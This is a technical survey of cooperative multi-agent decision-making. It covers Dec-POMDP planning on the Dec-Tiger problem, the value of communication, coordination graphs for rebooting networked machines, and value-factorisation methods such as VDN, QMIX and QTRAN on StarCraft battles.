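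No polynomial-time method can solve every such problem. This has been proved, whereas the corresponding claim for NP-complete problems is a conjecture. Planning for one agent with partial observations is intermediate in difficulty between this case and planning with a fully visible state, which takes polynomial time. It belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

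Approximation does not remove the difficulty. Oliehoek and colleagues report that finding a plan guaranteed to be within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-complete. A fast planner may find excellent plans, but it cannot be guaranteed to do so on every problem.

These results describe the worst case, and many problems have structure that makes them easier. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (2003), studied two Mars rovers that cannot affect each other's movements or resources. Their rewards still interact, since photographs of both sides of a rock are worth more together than separately, while two identical readings are partly redundant. The paper's method finds every plan for one rover that would be best against some plan of the other, pairs each with the other rover's best reply and keeps the best pair, which is always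 optimal.

### Improving one plan at a time

Nair and colleagues proposed Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). It starts with a random plan for each agent, holds Ben's fixed and computes Ann's best response. It then holds Ann's new plan fixed and improves Ben's, and alternates in this way until neither plan changes.

Once Ben's plan is fixed, what he has heard determines his next action, so Ann faces a problem for one agent. The hidden state is the tiger's position together with everything Ben has heard, and Ann keeps a probability for each combination. With best responses computed this way, the method planned seven steps in about 30 seconds on a computer of the time. A version that tried all of Ann's plans took over five minutes for three steps.

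The shared reward never falls from one round to the next, and there are finitely many plans, so the process stops. But it stops at the first Nash equilibrium it reaches, which may not be the best one. In Dec-Tiger, suppose Ben will listen once and then open the right door whatever he hears. Even if Ann hears the tiger on the right, she does best to open the right door with him. That yields −39.5 on average, compared with −84.5 for listening and −100 for opening the left door. This equilibrium is worth −17 on average, while the optimum is −4.

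Nair and colleagues found such a trap in a variant with no penalty for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is behind it. Both agents can then open that door at every step for an average of 10 per step, or 20 over two steps. Their method sometimes stopped at a plan worth −4, in which both agents always listen, because opening a door alone still loses 46 on average. Restarting from other random plans found the optimum.

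Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, try to avoid poor equilibria by making the agents optimistic at first. They illustrate this with a game in which the agents get 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 otherwise. If the partner chooses a with probability 0.9, then a yields 0.8 on average and b yields −8.4, so the best response is a and the pair ends up with 2. The optimistic agent instead ranks its actions by

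(1/λ) · log E[ e^(λ · reward) ]

which gives high rewards extra weight. With λ = 1, a scores 1.9 and b scores 3.7, so the agent switches to b and its partner follows. The planner then lowers λ to zero, so the final plan maximises the ordinary average. This is similar to lenient learning, except that the planner already knows the payoffs.

Optimism alone did not help in Dec-Tiger. Plans improved only when the planner changed them gradually, mixing each new plan with the old one. Without gradual changes, the agents listened at every step in all the tests and scored −20 over ten steps. With gradual changes alone they scored 8.42, and adding optimism raised the score to 13.76.

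### Planning from what everyone knows

Another way to plan is to imagine a coordinator who knows only what both agents know. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a rule, such as "open the right door if your latest sound came from the left, and otherwise listen". Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed this common-information approach in 2013. The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each can work out the same rules from what they both know, as long as they break ties the same way.

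Suppose that Ann and Ben learn each other's sounds one step late. Before the third action, both know the two sounds from the first step, and each has a private sound from the second. If the first sounds matched, the coordinator tells both to open the door opposite the one the sounds came from, whatever they heard in the second step. If the first sounds differed, it tells both to listen. The plan is worth 8.8 over three steps, compared with 5.19 if they never share anything.

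Without any sharing, the agents have in common only the plan and the number of steps taken. The coordinator can still calculate the probability of each combination of tiger position and private histories. After both agents have listened once, for example, the probability is 0.36 that the tiger is on the left and both heard it there. Jilles Dibangoye and three colleagues used this distribution, called the occupancy state, to recast the task as a decision problem for one planner.

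A move in this new problem is a pair of rules, one for each agent. The pair determines the expected reward and the next distribution exactly, so the problem is deterministic and the planner can again work step by step, but there are very many moves. After two sounds, each agent can choose among three actions for each of four possible histories, which gives 3⁴ = 81 rules per agent and 6,561 pairs. The planner can also use the value of one distribution to estimate the values of others, because the optimal value is a convex function of the distribution.

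Oliehoek and colleagues reduce the number of moves by merging histories that imply the same beliefs about the state and the partner. If both agents have only listened, it doesn't matter whether Ann heard left and then right or the reverse. Merging these histories leaves each agent with 27 rules, which makes 729 pairs. After ten rounds of listening, merging reduces 1,024 histories to 11, because only the number of sounds from each side matters.

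### What a message is worth

If Ann and Ben can tell each other at once, for free, what they have heard, they can act as one agent with two sets of ears. They open a door together when the combined evidence is strong enough:

| What the agents can share | Best value, two steps | Best value, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | 5.2 |
| Their sounds, one step late | −4 | 8.8 |
| Their sounds, at once | 10.8 | 13.0 |
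| Both see the tiger | 40 | 60 |

In the two-step problem, most of the gain from communication comes from a single message. If Ann tells Ben what she heard, both can open the door her sound favors, for an expected reward of 7.5 (−2 for listening plus 9.5 for opening). Ben should open the same door as Ann even if he heard the opposite. In that case he thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and joining her yields an expected −15, compared with −46 if she opens it alone. If Ben also replies, they can listen again when their sounds differ, which adds 3.3 to the expected reward.

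If each message subtracts 5 from the shared reward, sending nothing still yields −4, one message from Ann yields 2.5, and a message from each yields 0.8. The pair does better if Ann sends a message and Ben replies only when he heard something different from what she reported. Ann takes his silence to mean that they agree. Ben replies 25.5 per cent of the time, and the plan yields 4.5. They could do still better by agreeing that silence from Ann means "left", but they would have to settle that convention in advance too.

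The value of communication also depends on its timing. In the three-step problem, sharing sounds just before the last action yields the full 13.0. Sharing after the first step adds nothing, because the pair should listen a second time whatever the first sounds were. One exchange is therefore worth up to 7.8, and a second would not increase the value further.

Goldman and Zilberstein proved that agents who can send messages need only exchange their observations to act optimally. They also showed that allowing communication does not lower the worst-case complexity of any problem class they studied, since the planner must also choose when agents communicate. In their practical method, each agent follows its own plan until a rule triggers communication, when the agents share what they know and plan again. Free and instant communication makes planning easier, because the team can then plan as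 a single agent with partial observations.

### How far current solvers get

The values in the table above also help in planning for agents that cannot communicate. Extra information can never lower the best achievable value, so Ann and Ben can earn at most what a better-informed team could. Multiagent A*, a method from 2005, fixes the agents' rules one step at a time from the start and uses such an upper bound to estimate the value of the remaining steps. It discards a partial plan if the value of the steps fixed so far plus this estimate is below the value of a complete plan it has already found.

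A tighter bound makes the search much faster. When Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis ran the search on the four-step problem using the bound for agents who see the tiger, it evaluated 37.5 billion partial plans and took five days. With the tighter bound, for agents who share what they hear one step late, it evaluated 301 million and took 53 minutes.

In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Jansen and Junges (2024) gave up the guarantee of optimality to handle much longer problems. Their agents remember only the last few sounds they heard, up to three in these tests, and the search drops the least promising partial plans. Sinha and colleagues' planner uses even less memory, with only two memory states per agent besides the current sound in the table below.

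| Steps | Best responses (2026) | Forward search (2024) | Distributions of histories (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| 100 | 120.3 | 170.9 | 170.9 |

Koops and colleagues also calculated upper bounds of 101.3 for 50 steps and 206.4 for 100, so the best plans in the table may still be some way from optimal. They note that better plans for 50 steps already exist, which use the last four sounds. Sinha and colleagues' result for 100 steps rose to 152.0 with four memory states and fell to −123.0 with one. Agents without memory did nearly as well as others on two benchmarks with far more states, so the number of states in a problem is a poor guide to its difficulty.

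Other recent work exploits structure in the problem. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) adapts a descendant of JESP to large problems in which actions have predictable effects. Dec-Tiger is not one of these problems because its resets are random. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) uses Dec-Tiger as an example of a problem that a planner can rewrite in terms of how many agents take each action. This works because the reward depends on how many agents open each door, not on which agents do.

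### Team theory and Witsenhausen's counterexample

Economists studied teams with private information long before computer scientists did. Jacob Marschak set out the elements of a theory of teams in 1955, and he and Roy Radner published *Economic Theory of Teams* in 1972. They studied organisations whose members share one goal but know different things, such as a firm whose salespeople know the demand and whose factory managers know the costs. They asked what rule each member should follow and whether a report is worth the cost of sending it, as in the calculation of Ann's message.

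Team theorists call a set of rules person-by-person optimal if it is a Nash equilibrium of the common-payoff game. Radner showed in 1962 that for certain smooth, concave payoffs, such rules are also the best for the team. This result does not hold in Dec-Tiger, where actions are discrete and separated by large penalties, so JESP is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

Radner's result also assumes that what each member knows doesn't depend on what the others do. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed how much can change without this assumption. In his problem, a number x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in a common version, standard deviation 5. One controller sees x and may add any amount u to it, with a penalty of 0.04u². A second controller sees only the result plus noise with standard deviation 1 and has to estimate the result, with a penalty equal to the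 squared error.

In Witsenhausen's problem, the dynamics are linear, the loss is quadratic and the random variables are normally distributed. A single controller who remembers everything has an optimal linear rule in such problems, but Witsenhausen's problem has two controllers, and nonlinear rules can do better. The best linear rules have a loss of about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive x to 5 and every negative x to −5, the loss is about 0.40. The second controller can then nearly always tell which of the two values it is, so its error adds almost nothing to the loss. Later searches found rules with a loss of about 0.17.

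The first controller's action thus serves as both a correction and a message. A planner that looks for the best action at each step, without considering what the partner can learn from that action, will miss such rules. Ann can hardly signal this way in Dec-Tiger, because opening a door only turns Ben's next sound into noise.

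## Many agents at once: keeping a computer network running

The tiger problem is hard because each agent hears things that the other does not. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001) studied a problem that is hard because there are many agents, even though they can see everything they need. In their problem, each machine in a computer network has its own agent, which decides at every step whether to reboot the machine or leave it running.

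A machine has a status (good, faulty or dead) and a load (idle, loaded or finished). In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002), an idle machine receives a new job with probability 0.5. A good machine finishes its job with probability 0.5 at each step, and a faulty one with probability 0.25. A dead machine does nothing until its agent reboots it. Rebooting restores the status to good but loses any job in progress. The team receives a reward of 1 for each finished job, with a discount factor of 0.95. Machines fail at random, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail, so a reboot also protects the machines nearby.

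Each machine has nine possible conditions and two possible actions, which multiply across the network:

| Machines | Joint actions | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 6,561 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.5 billion |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 4 × 10²⁸ |

A table of Q-values for ten machines would need 3.6 trillion entries. But a reboot directly affects only one machine and its neighbours, and Guestrin and his co-authors' method uses this fact.

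### Choosing a joint action one agent at a time

Suppose the team's value is a sum of small terms, each involving only a few agents. A coordination graph has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents whose actions appear in the same term. For example, let four machines form a ring, with agents Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan:

Q = Q₁(Ann, Ben) + Q₂(Ben, Dan) + Q₃(Ann, Cat) + Q₄(Cat, Dan)

Ann and Dan share no term, and neither do Ben and Cat. With invented values for one particular state, the terms might be:

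| Pair | Both wait | Only the second reboots | Only the first reboots | Both reboot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, Dan | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Ann, Cat | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Cat, Dan | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Variable elimination finds the best joint action by removing one agent at a time. Dan appears only in Q₂ and Q₄, so his best action depends only on what Ben and Cat do. He works out his best reply to each of their four combinations, passes the resulting values to Cat, and drops out. Cat adds her term with Ann and finds her own best replies. She passes her values to Ben, who does the same:

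| Agent | What the others do | Best reply | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Ben waits, Cat waits | reboot | 9 |
| Dan | Ben waits, Cat reboots | wait | 8 |
| Dan | Ben reboots, Cat waits | wait | 6 |
| Dan | Ben reboots, Cat reboots | wait | 11 |
| Cat | Ann waits, Ben waits | wait | 13 |
| Cat | Ann waits, Ben reboots | reboot | 14 |
| Cat | Ann reboots, Ben waits | wait | 15 |
| Cat | Ann reboots, Ben reboots | reboot | 13 |
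| Ben | Ann waits | reboot | 19 |
| Ben | Ann reboots | wait | 18 |

Ann now sees that waiting leads to 19 and rebooting to 18, so she waits. The choices then travel back in the opposite order. Ben looks up his reply to Ann and reboots, Cat looks up hers to both of them and reboots, and Dan waits. The four terms are 5, 5, 3 and 6, which add up to 19.

The result is optimal whatever order the agents go in. If two replies are equally good, an agent can choose either, because it announces its choice. Agents that cannot talk can each run the whole procedure alone if they also share a tie-breaking convention.

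### What elimination costs

In the four-machine ring, elimination takes 20 additions, compared with 48 for evaluating all 16 joint actions. The saving grows quickly with the size of the ring, because eliminating a machine still involves only two neighbours. A ring of 30 machines takes 228 additions, while a full search would compare about a billion joint actions.

The computation grows exponentially with the graph's induced width, which is the largest number of other agents that any agent has to consider when its turn comes. A ring has width 2. A star, with one server linked to many clients, has width 1 if the clients go first. If the server of a 15-machine star goes first, it has to choose an action for each of the 16,384 combinations of its clients' actions. Finding the best order is NP-complete, but removing the agent with the fewest neighbours first usually works well. No order helps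 if every agent shares a term with every other, because the first agent must consider all the others.

Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, measured how quickly this becomes a problem. On random graphs of 15 agents, with five actions and about five neighbours each, elimination took 23.8 seconds on average. With ten actions per agent, elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 densest graphs.

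### Approximate messages on dense graphs

Kok and Vlassis's alternative is max-plus, in which neighbours keep exchanging short messages. A message gives one number for each action the receiver could take, namely the best total the sender can promise if the receiver takes it. For example, Dan's message to Ben is

m(b) = max over Dan's actions d of [ Q₂(b, d) + Cat's latest message to Dan about d ]

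In the first round Dan has heard nothing from Cat, so he reports 6 if Ben waits and 5 if Ben reboots. Each agent adds up the messages from all its neighbours and prefers the action with the highest total. A message covers only the receiver's own actions, so its size does not grow with the number of neighbours.

If the graph has no loops, the messages settle and yield the optimal joint action. In a graph with loops, an agent's message eventually comes back to it as part of its neighbours' messages, so the agents count some terms more than once. When all four agents in the ring send messages at the same time, they all prefer the right action from the fourth round on, and the strength of their preferences stops changing after the ninth. But Ann then thinks waiting is better by 3, when the true difference is 1.

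On denser graphs the messages may never settle, and the preferred joint action can swing between good and bad. Kok and Vlassis subtract the average from each message to stop the numbers growing, and have the team remember the best joint action found so far. This version found near-optimal joint actions on all their sets of graphs. A hundred rounds took about 10 milliseconds on the graphs where elimination took 23.8 seconds. Elimination was faster when agents had fewer than about 2.5 neighbours on average. Both methods need the team's value to be a plain sum. *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) points out that this limit applies to the whole family of message-passing methods.

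### Where the value terms come from

In the network problem the true long-run value is not a sum of small terms. A fault can spread from machine to machine, so over enough steps the prospects of one machine depend on the whole network. Guestrin, Koller and Parr therefore approximate the value of a state x as a weighted sum of simple functions:

V(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₖhₖ(x)

One such function might be 1 if machine 3 is good and 0 otherwise. Its expected value at the next step depends only on the current condition of machine 3 and its neighbours and on whether agent 3 reboots. The reward is a sum over machines, so the Q-value is also a sum of terms that each depend on only a few machines and agents.

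The choice of functions determines which agents have to coordinate. If each function describes a single machine, each term contains only one agent's action, and the graph has no edges. If a function describes two neighbouring machines together, its expected value depends on both agents' actions, so those two agents share an edge.

A linear program finds the weights. Its exact version treats the value of every state as an unknown:

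minimise Σ α(x) · V(x)
subject to V(x) ≥ R(x, a) + γ · Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′), for every state x and joint action a

The α(x) are positive weights that add up to 1. Any V that meets the constraints is at least as high as the optimal value in every state, so the lowest such V is the optimal value. Replacing V with the weighted sum leaves only 180 unknowns for 30 machines with single-machine functions, but there would still be about 5 × 10³⁷ constraints.

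Guestrin and his co-authors replace all of these with one condition:

0 ≥ max over x and a of [ R(x, a) + Σ wⱼ · (γ · gⱼ(x, a) − hⱼ(x)) ]

where gⱼ is the expected value of hⱼ at the next step. The bracket is a sum of small terms, so variable elimination can find its maximum, with the machines' conditions treated in the same way as actions. The weights are still unknown at this stage, so each entry in an elimination table becomes an extra unknown in the program. In the ring example, Dan's entry for the case where Ben and Cat both wait would be an unknown u with two constraints:

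u ≥ Q₂(wait, wait) + Q₄(wait, wait)
u ≥ Q₂(wait, reboot) + Q₄(wait, reboot)

The number of constraints is now exponential only in the width of the graph. The smaller program has the same solution as the larger one, so the only approximation comes from the choice of functions. In general, there is no guarantee that the chosen functions can come close to the true value.

For each network shape and type of function, the running time grew linearly with the number of agents. The largest problems had over 10²⁸ states and a billion joint actions. Functions defined on neighbouring pairs worked on a star network, but on a ring of rings they made the graph too wide for the method to handle.

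The team compared its policies with two methods in which agents learn separately but share rewards or value estimates with their neighbours. The planned policies earned significantly more reward on both the star and the ring of rings, even with single-machine functions, which need no communication while the agents act. But the planner was given the probabilities, while the other two methods had to learn from 10,000 steps of experience. Pair functions increased the reward slightly on the star. With them, the server's agent reboots a faulty server even if this loses a job, while a client's agent waits until the job ends or the machine dies.

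### Learning the terms from experience

Coordinated reinforcement learning, introduced in the 2002 paper, keeps the graph but learns the terms without a model. In its Q-learning version, each agent holds one term, which covers its own action and those of some neighbours. After each step, the agents find the best next joint action by variable elimination and compute the usual Q-learning error for the sum of all the terms. Each agent then uses that error to correct its own term.

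The paper's experiments used a different version, which repeatedly fits the weights to one fixed batch of recorded steps. It needed about 600 steps of random play per machine, or 9,000 steps for 15 machines, which have about 7 × 10¹⁸ combinations of state and joint action. The learned policies were about as good as the planned ones on stars of up to 15 machines and rings of rings of up to 18. The model gave the learner considerable help, because Guestrin and colleagues built the functions that the learner weighted by running the planner's functions through the true transition probabilities, though they say the learner made no use of the model.

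Kok and Vlassis tested the Q-learning version on a game for 12 agents with four actions each. Each edge has its own payoffs. One pair of actions usually has the highest payoff, but if only one of the two agents takes its action from that pair, the payoff is zero. They compared this version with their own method, Sparse Cooperative Q-learning, which corrects each term using only the rewards of the agents involved. The table gives the payoff after 15,000 rounds as a percentage of the optimum, for graphs with one to two neighbours per agent and with four to five.

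| Method | Values stored, sparse / dense | Payoff, sparse / dense |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 48 / 48 | 87 / 84 |
| Random search that remembers the best joint action | – | 93 / 91 |
| Coordinated Q-learning, one term per agent | 528 / 33,792 | 41 / too slow |
| Sparse Cooperative, one term per agent | 528 / 33,792 | 100 / too slow |
| Sparse Cooperative, one term per edge, with elimination | 152 / 440 | 99 / 98 |
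| Sparse Cooperative, one term per edge, with max-plus | 152 / 440 | 99 / 96 |

Coordinated Q-learning did no better than choosing at random because its values grew without limit. This probably happened because each of the 12 agents corrects its own term using the full error. With a learning rate of 0.2, each update moves the sum by 2.4 times the error, which leaves a larger error than before. A rate below 1/6 would have prevented this, so the result is weak evidence about coordination graphs in general.

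Tables cannot handle problems with very many states. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) replaced the tables with neural networks in *Deep Coordination Graphs*. One network estimates the payoff for every pair of agents from the two agents' histories, so the experience of one pair helps train the others. The agents then choose a joint action by max-plus.

In the main test, eight hunters chase eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Two hunters who strike an adjacent prey together earn 10, and a hunter who strikes alone incurs a penalty. These payoffs produce relative overgeneralisation, as in the climbing game. With no penalty, a version with one value function per agent and no pairwise terms did as well as the full graph, which connects all 28 pairs of hunters. The simpler version failed completely once the penalty reached 1.5, while the full graph succeeded in every run with a penalty of 2. Each round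 of messages takes on the order of 2,400 operations, whereas the hunters have 1.7 million possible joint actions.

### When the graph is wrong

In the reboot problem, the graph came from the physical network, and in many tasks a designer can connect agents that are close together. When Böhmer and colleagues left out edges by connecting the hunters only in a line, a ring or a star, some runs were nearly optimal and others scored nothing. They suggest that in the failed runs the early successes happened between hunters with no edge, and that the hunters then stopped trying to strike before any connected pair had learned that striking is rewarded. They recommend connecting every pair if nothing is known about the task.

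Pairwise value functions can be too simple for a task even when every pair of agents has one. In Kok and Vlassis's sensor network, eight sensors track two targets, and at least three sensors have to focus on a target to hit it. The best pairwise learner averaged a reward of 28.9 per episode, while a hand-written optimal policy with the same amount of exploration averaged 38.5. A learner with one table for all joint actions could represent the three-sensor requirement exactly, but it averaged only 19.1 because it had many more values to learn.

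Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, prove that some payoffs lie beyond any sum of pairwise terms. Let three agents each choose 0 or 1, and pay the team 1 if the number of 1s is even. Add up the payoffs of the four joint actions with an even number of 1s and subtract the other four. In any sum of single and pairwise terms, each term appears equally often with a plus and a minus, so the result must be 0. Here it is 4. (The paper's own arithmetic gives −2, but all that matters is that the result is not zero.)

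Other researchers have the agents learn the graph. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) looks for graphs with few edges, because passing messages before every action takes too much computation and communication for most applications. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets the strength of each connection based on what the agents currently observe, using attention, a neural-network technique that learns how much weight to give each input. Its agents no longer search for the best joint action over explicit payoff terms.

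### Work from 2025 and 2026

Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much agents acting in a fixed order need to know about one another's choices. They give an example with three agents in a line, who get 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. If the agents choose separately, they can get stuck at 1.2. If the second agent sees the first's choice and the third sees the second's, the first can switch to 0 and the others will follow. But if the middle agent goes last and sees both of the others' choices, the team can still get stuck, because neither outer agent gains by switching alone.

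Their theorem requires each agent to see the choice of every earlier agent who has an edge to it or to anyone who acts after it. If every agent sees these choices, and none can improve its rule for responding to what it sees, the team's policy is optimal. In the ring of four machines, with the order Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan, Ben sees Ann's choice, Cat sees Ann's and Ben's, and Dan sees Ben's and Cat's. The agents needed these same choices to look up their replies in variable elimination. The theorem assumes that the graph is correct and that every agent sees the state.

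*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to teams that must respect constraints. It assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that agents affect one another only through rewards and costs, such as a penalty for a collision. Under these assumptions, the long-run value splits exactly into regional terms. The reboot problem needed an approximation because faults spread between machines, so a machine's next state depends on more than its own state and action.

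Gupta and colleagues also argue that agents who choose independently face a limit that better value functions cannot remove. They calculate that if exactly two of five drones must climb, the drones succeed at most 34.6 per cent of the time. But this limit holds only if every drone climbs with the same probability, since a convention that names which two climb succeeds every time.

A convention does not help in their harder test, where each of six agents sees a private score and the two with the highest scores must act. Their method, which lets agents exchange information about their available actions and observations before choosing, succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for deep coordination graphs. Pairwise terms can pick out the right two agents in this game. One set of terms can penalise any total other than two, and another can penalise a pair in which only the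 lower scorer acts. So the weaker result probably comes from how the pairwise method learned or passed its messages, rather than from a limit on what pairs can express.

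## Deep learning for teams: StarCraft battles

Agents with a coordination graph exchange messages before they act, or each run the same search. Much of the research on teams of neural networks instead concerns agents that choose separately, each based on what it can see. The best-known test of such agents is a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced this benchmark, known as SMAC, because most researchers were testing their methods on small problems of their own, which made progress hard to measure.

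### Battles with local views

In SMAC, each StarCraft unit has its own agent, whereas a player normally commands the whole army. The team fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI, in 14 scenarios that range from two units against one to 27 marines against 30. An agent sees units within a radius of 9 and can shoot at enemies within 6. It cannot tell a teammate that is out of sight from one that is dead. A living unit can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy, so a marine in the largest battle has up to 35 actions and the team has about 5 × 10⁴¹ joint actions.

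The whole team receives one reward, which depends on the damage it does, the enemies it kills and whether it wins. To win, the units usually have to concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time. But if too many shoot at an enemy that is nearly dead, they waste shots, so each unit's best target depends on the others' targets. In one scenario, six units have to block a narrow passage together to hold off 24 enemies.

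In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra (2023) distinguish physical limits, such as communication range, from limits that designers add. SMAC's designers added theirs, since StarCraft would let one program command every unit.

### Training together and acting apart

Because the battles are simulations, a learning algorithm can use the full map and every agent's observations during training. Only the finished policies are limited to what a single unit sees. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Similarly, Ann and Ben planned together in the tiger problem and then acted on private information.

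Two simpler options are to train one network that chooses everybody's actions, or to let each agent learn alone. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, tried both on two-player maze tasks, and both did poorly. The single network often left one agent idle, because once the first agent had learned something useful, the second agent's exploration got in its way and lowered the team's reward. Agents that learned alone received rewards for things their partner had done out of sight, and could not tell which rewards their own actions had caused.

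Both failures involve credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward.

### Writing the team's value as a sum

Sunehag and colleagues' solution, the value-decomposition network or VDN, gives each agent its own network. The network takes the agent's history of observations and actions, h, and produces a value for each possible action. During training, the algorithm adds up the values of the actions the agents took:

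Q(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

It treats this sum as the team's Q-value and adjusts all the networks to reduce the usual Q-learning error, without giving any agent its own reward.

The sum is largest when every term is largest, so each agent can find its part of the best joint action by looking only at its own values. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out that this also makes training scale well. Five agents with 11 actions each have 161,051 joint actions but need to compare only 55 values.

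In one of the maze tasks, the team scored 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for delivering it. The agents' networks learned to separate these rewards, and each agent's value rose mainly when that agent was about to score. On average across seven tasks, versions of VDN did better than both the single network and the separate learners.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out how a sum assigns credit. If all agents see the state and explore independently, the best-fitting value for one agent's action is

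average return when the agent takes that action − (n − 1)/n × average return overall

for n agents, up to constants that do not affect anyone's choice. If every joint action yields 10, for example, two agents get a value of 5 each.

### What sums and monotonic mixing cannot express

Agents can choose separately and still reach the team's best joint action if each agent's highest-valued action is part of it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named this condition Individual-Global-Max (IGM) in *QTRAN*. Summing the agents' values always satisfies IGM for the sum itself, but the sum may be a poor estimate of the true team values.

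*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a small network that mixes the agents' values. The mixing can change with the state of the battle, but it must be monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's value can never lower the total. The team therefore still gets the highest total when each agent picks the action it values most. QMIX can represent rewards that a sum can't, such as one that the team gets only if everyone acts.

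In the left-or-right problem, the best-fitting sum gives 0.5 to all four joint actions, so the agents have no preference. Monotonic mixing has two equally good fits. One gives 1 to left-left and 1/3 to everything else, and the other does the same for right-right. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents this as a theoretical weakness, because the training target is not unique. But either fit also settles the tie, since central training gives both agents values from the same fit.

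Monotonic mixing has a more serious limit. It cannot represent a game in which an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what the others do. Son and colleagues use this game, where A is good only if both agents choose it:

| | Ben plays A | Ben plays B | Ben plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Ann plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If both agents explore at random, A averages −5.3, B and C average −4, and the overall average is −4.4. The formula above gives each agent a value of −5.3 + 2.2 = −3.1 for A and −4 + 2.2 = −1.8 for B or C. The best sum therefore assigns −6.2 to (A, A), whose true payoff is 8, and −3.6 to (B, B), whose true payoff is 0. This is relative overgeneralisation again, despite central training.

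Son and colleagues trained three methods on 20,000 rounds of random play. The table compares the payoffs with the best sum and the totals from which the trained agents choose their actions:

| | Payoff | Best sum | QMIX, trained | QTRAN, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −6.2 | −8.1 | 8.0 |
| Only one plays A | −12 | −4.9 | −8.1 | 1.9 to 6.1 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.2 |

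QMIX's −8.1 is close to the average of the five payoffs in A's row and column. Rashid and colleagues say that the best monotonic fit gives −12 to (A, A), but setting those five entries to −8 fits better, with a total squared error of 320 compared with 400 for their fit. The best monotonic fit gives 8 to (A, A) and −6 to every other entry, with an error of 288, and would lead both agents to choose A. QMIX probably misses it because training adjusts the networks in small steps, and A looks like the worst action at the start.

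Their broader point does hold in a slightly larger game. Suppose each agent has a fourth action, D, with the same payoffs as B and C. The best monotonic fit assigns (A, A) a value of −9.1, with an error of 343, while the best fit that favours A has an error of 518. Even agents trained perfectly on random play would choose the wrong action.

### QTRAN, weighted QMIX and QPLEX

QTRAN keeps the sum but no longer requires it to match the true values. A separate network, with no such restriction, estimates the value of the joint action. The agents' values then only have to meet two conditions: their sum must equal the joint value at the joint action the agents prefer, and must be at least as high as the joint value everywhere else. (Under partial observability, the method adds a correction to the sum.)

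In the game above, both agents could value A at 4 and the other actions at 0. The sums are then 8, 4 and 0, compared with true payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, so both conditions hold. These conditions guarantee the right choice because no joint action can be worth more than its sum, and no sum is higher than the one for (A, A).

In practice, QTRAN enforces these conditions by adding penalties to the training error, so they hold only approximately. It did well in a task where a predator loses points for catching prey alone, while VDN and QMIX teams of four learned to run away from the prey when the penalty was high. On StarCraft, Samvelyan and colleagues found that QTRAN did badly on one of the three easy scenarios they tried and was much slower than VDN and QMIX on another. Amato warns that people often misread QTRAN's proofs, which show that the method satisfies IGM but not that it can represent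 every value function that does.

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing but gives some errors more weight than others. One version gives full weight to the joint action that seems best and a smaller weight to the rest. Another gives full weight to any joint action whose value the mixed total underestimates, because that action might be the best one. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with a small enough weight on the rest, both versions identify the best joint action in any game. In the four-action game, a weight of 0.1 reduces the error of the fit that favours A to 52, compared with 150 for the mistaken fit.

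The proof assumes exact values and perfect fitting. With neural networks, weighted QMIX solved a predator task with a penalty of −2, where ordinary QMIX failed. It also coped better with heavy exploration in several StarCraft scenarios. On the narrow-passage scenario, weighted QMIX initially won no battles, while QMIX won some when it explored for longer. Changing the architecture of weighted QMIX's unrestricted network improved its result considerably.

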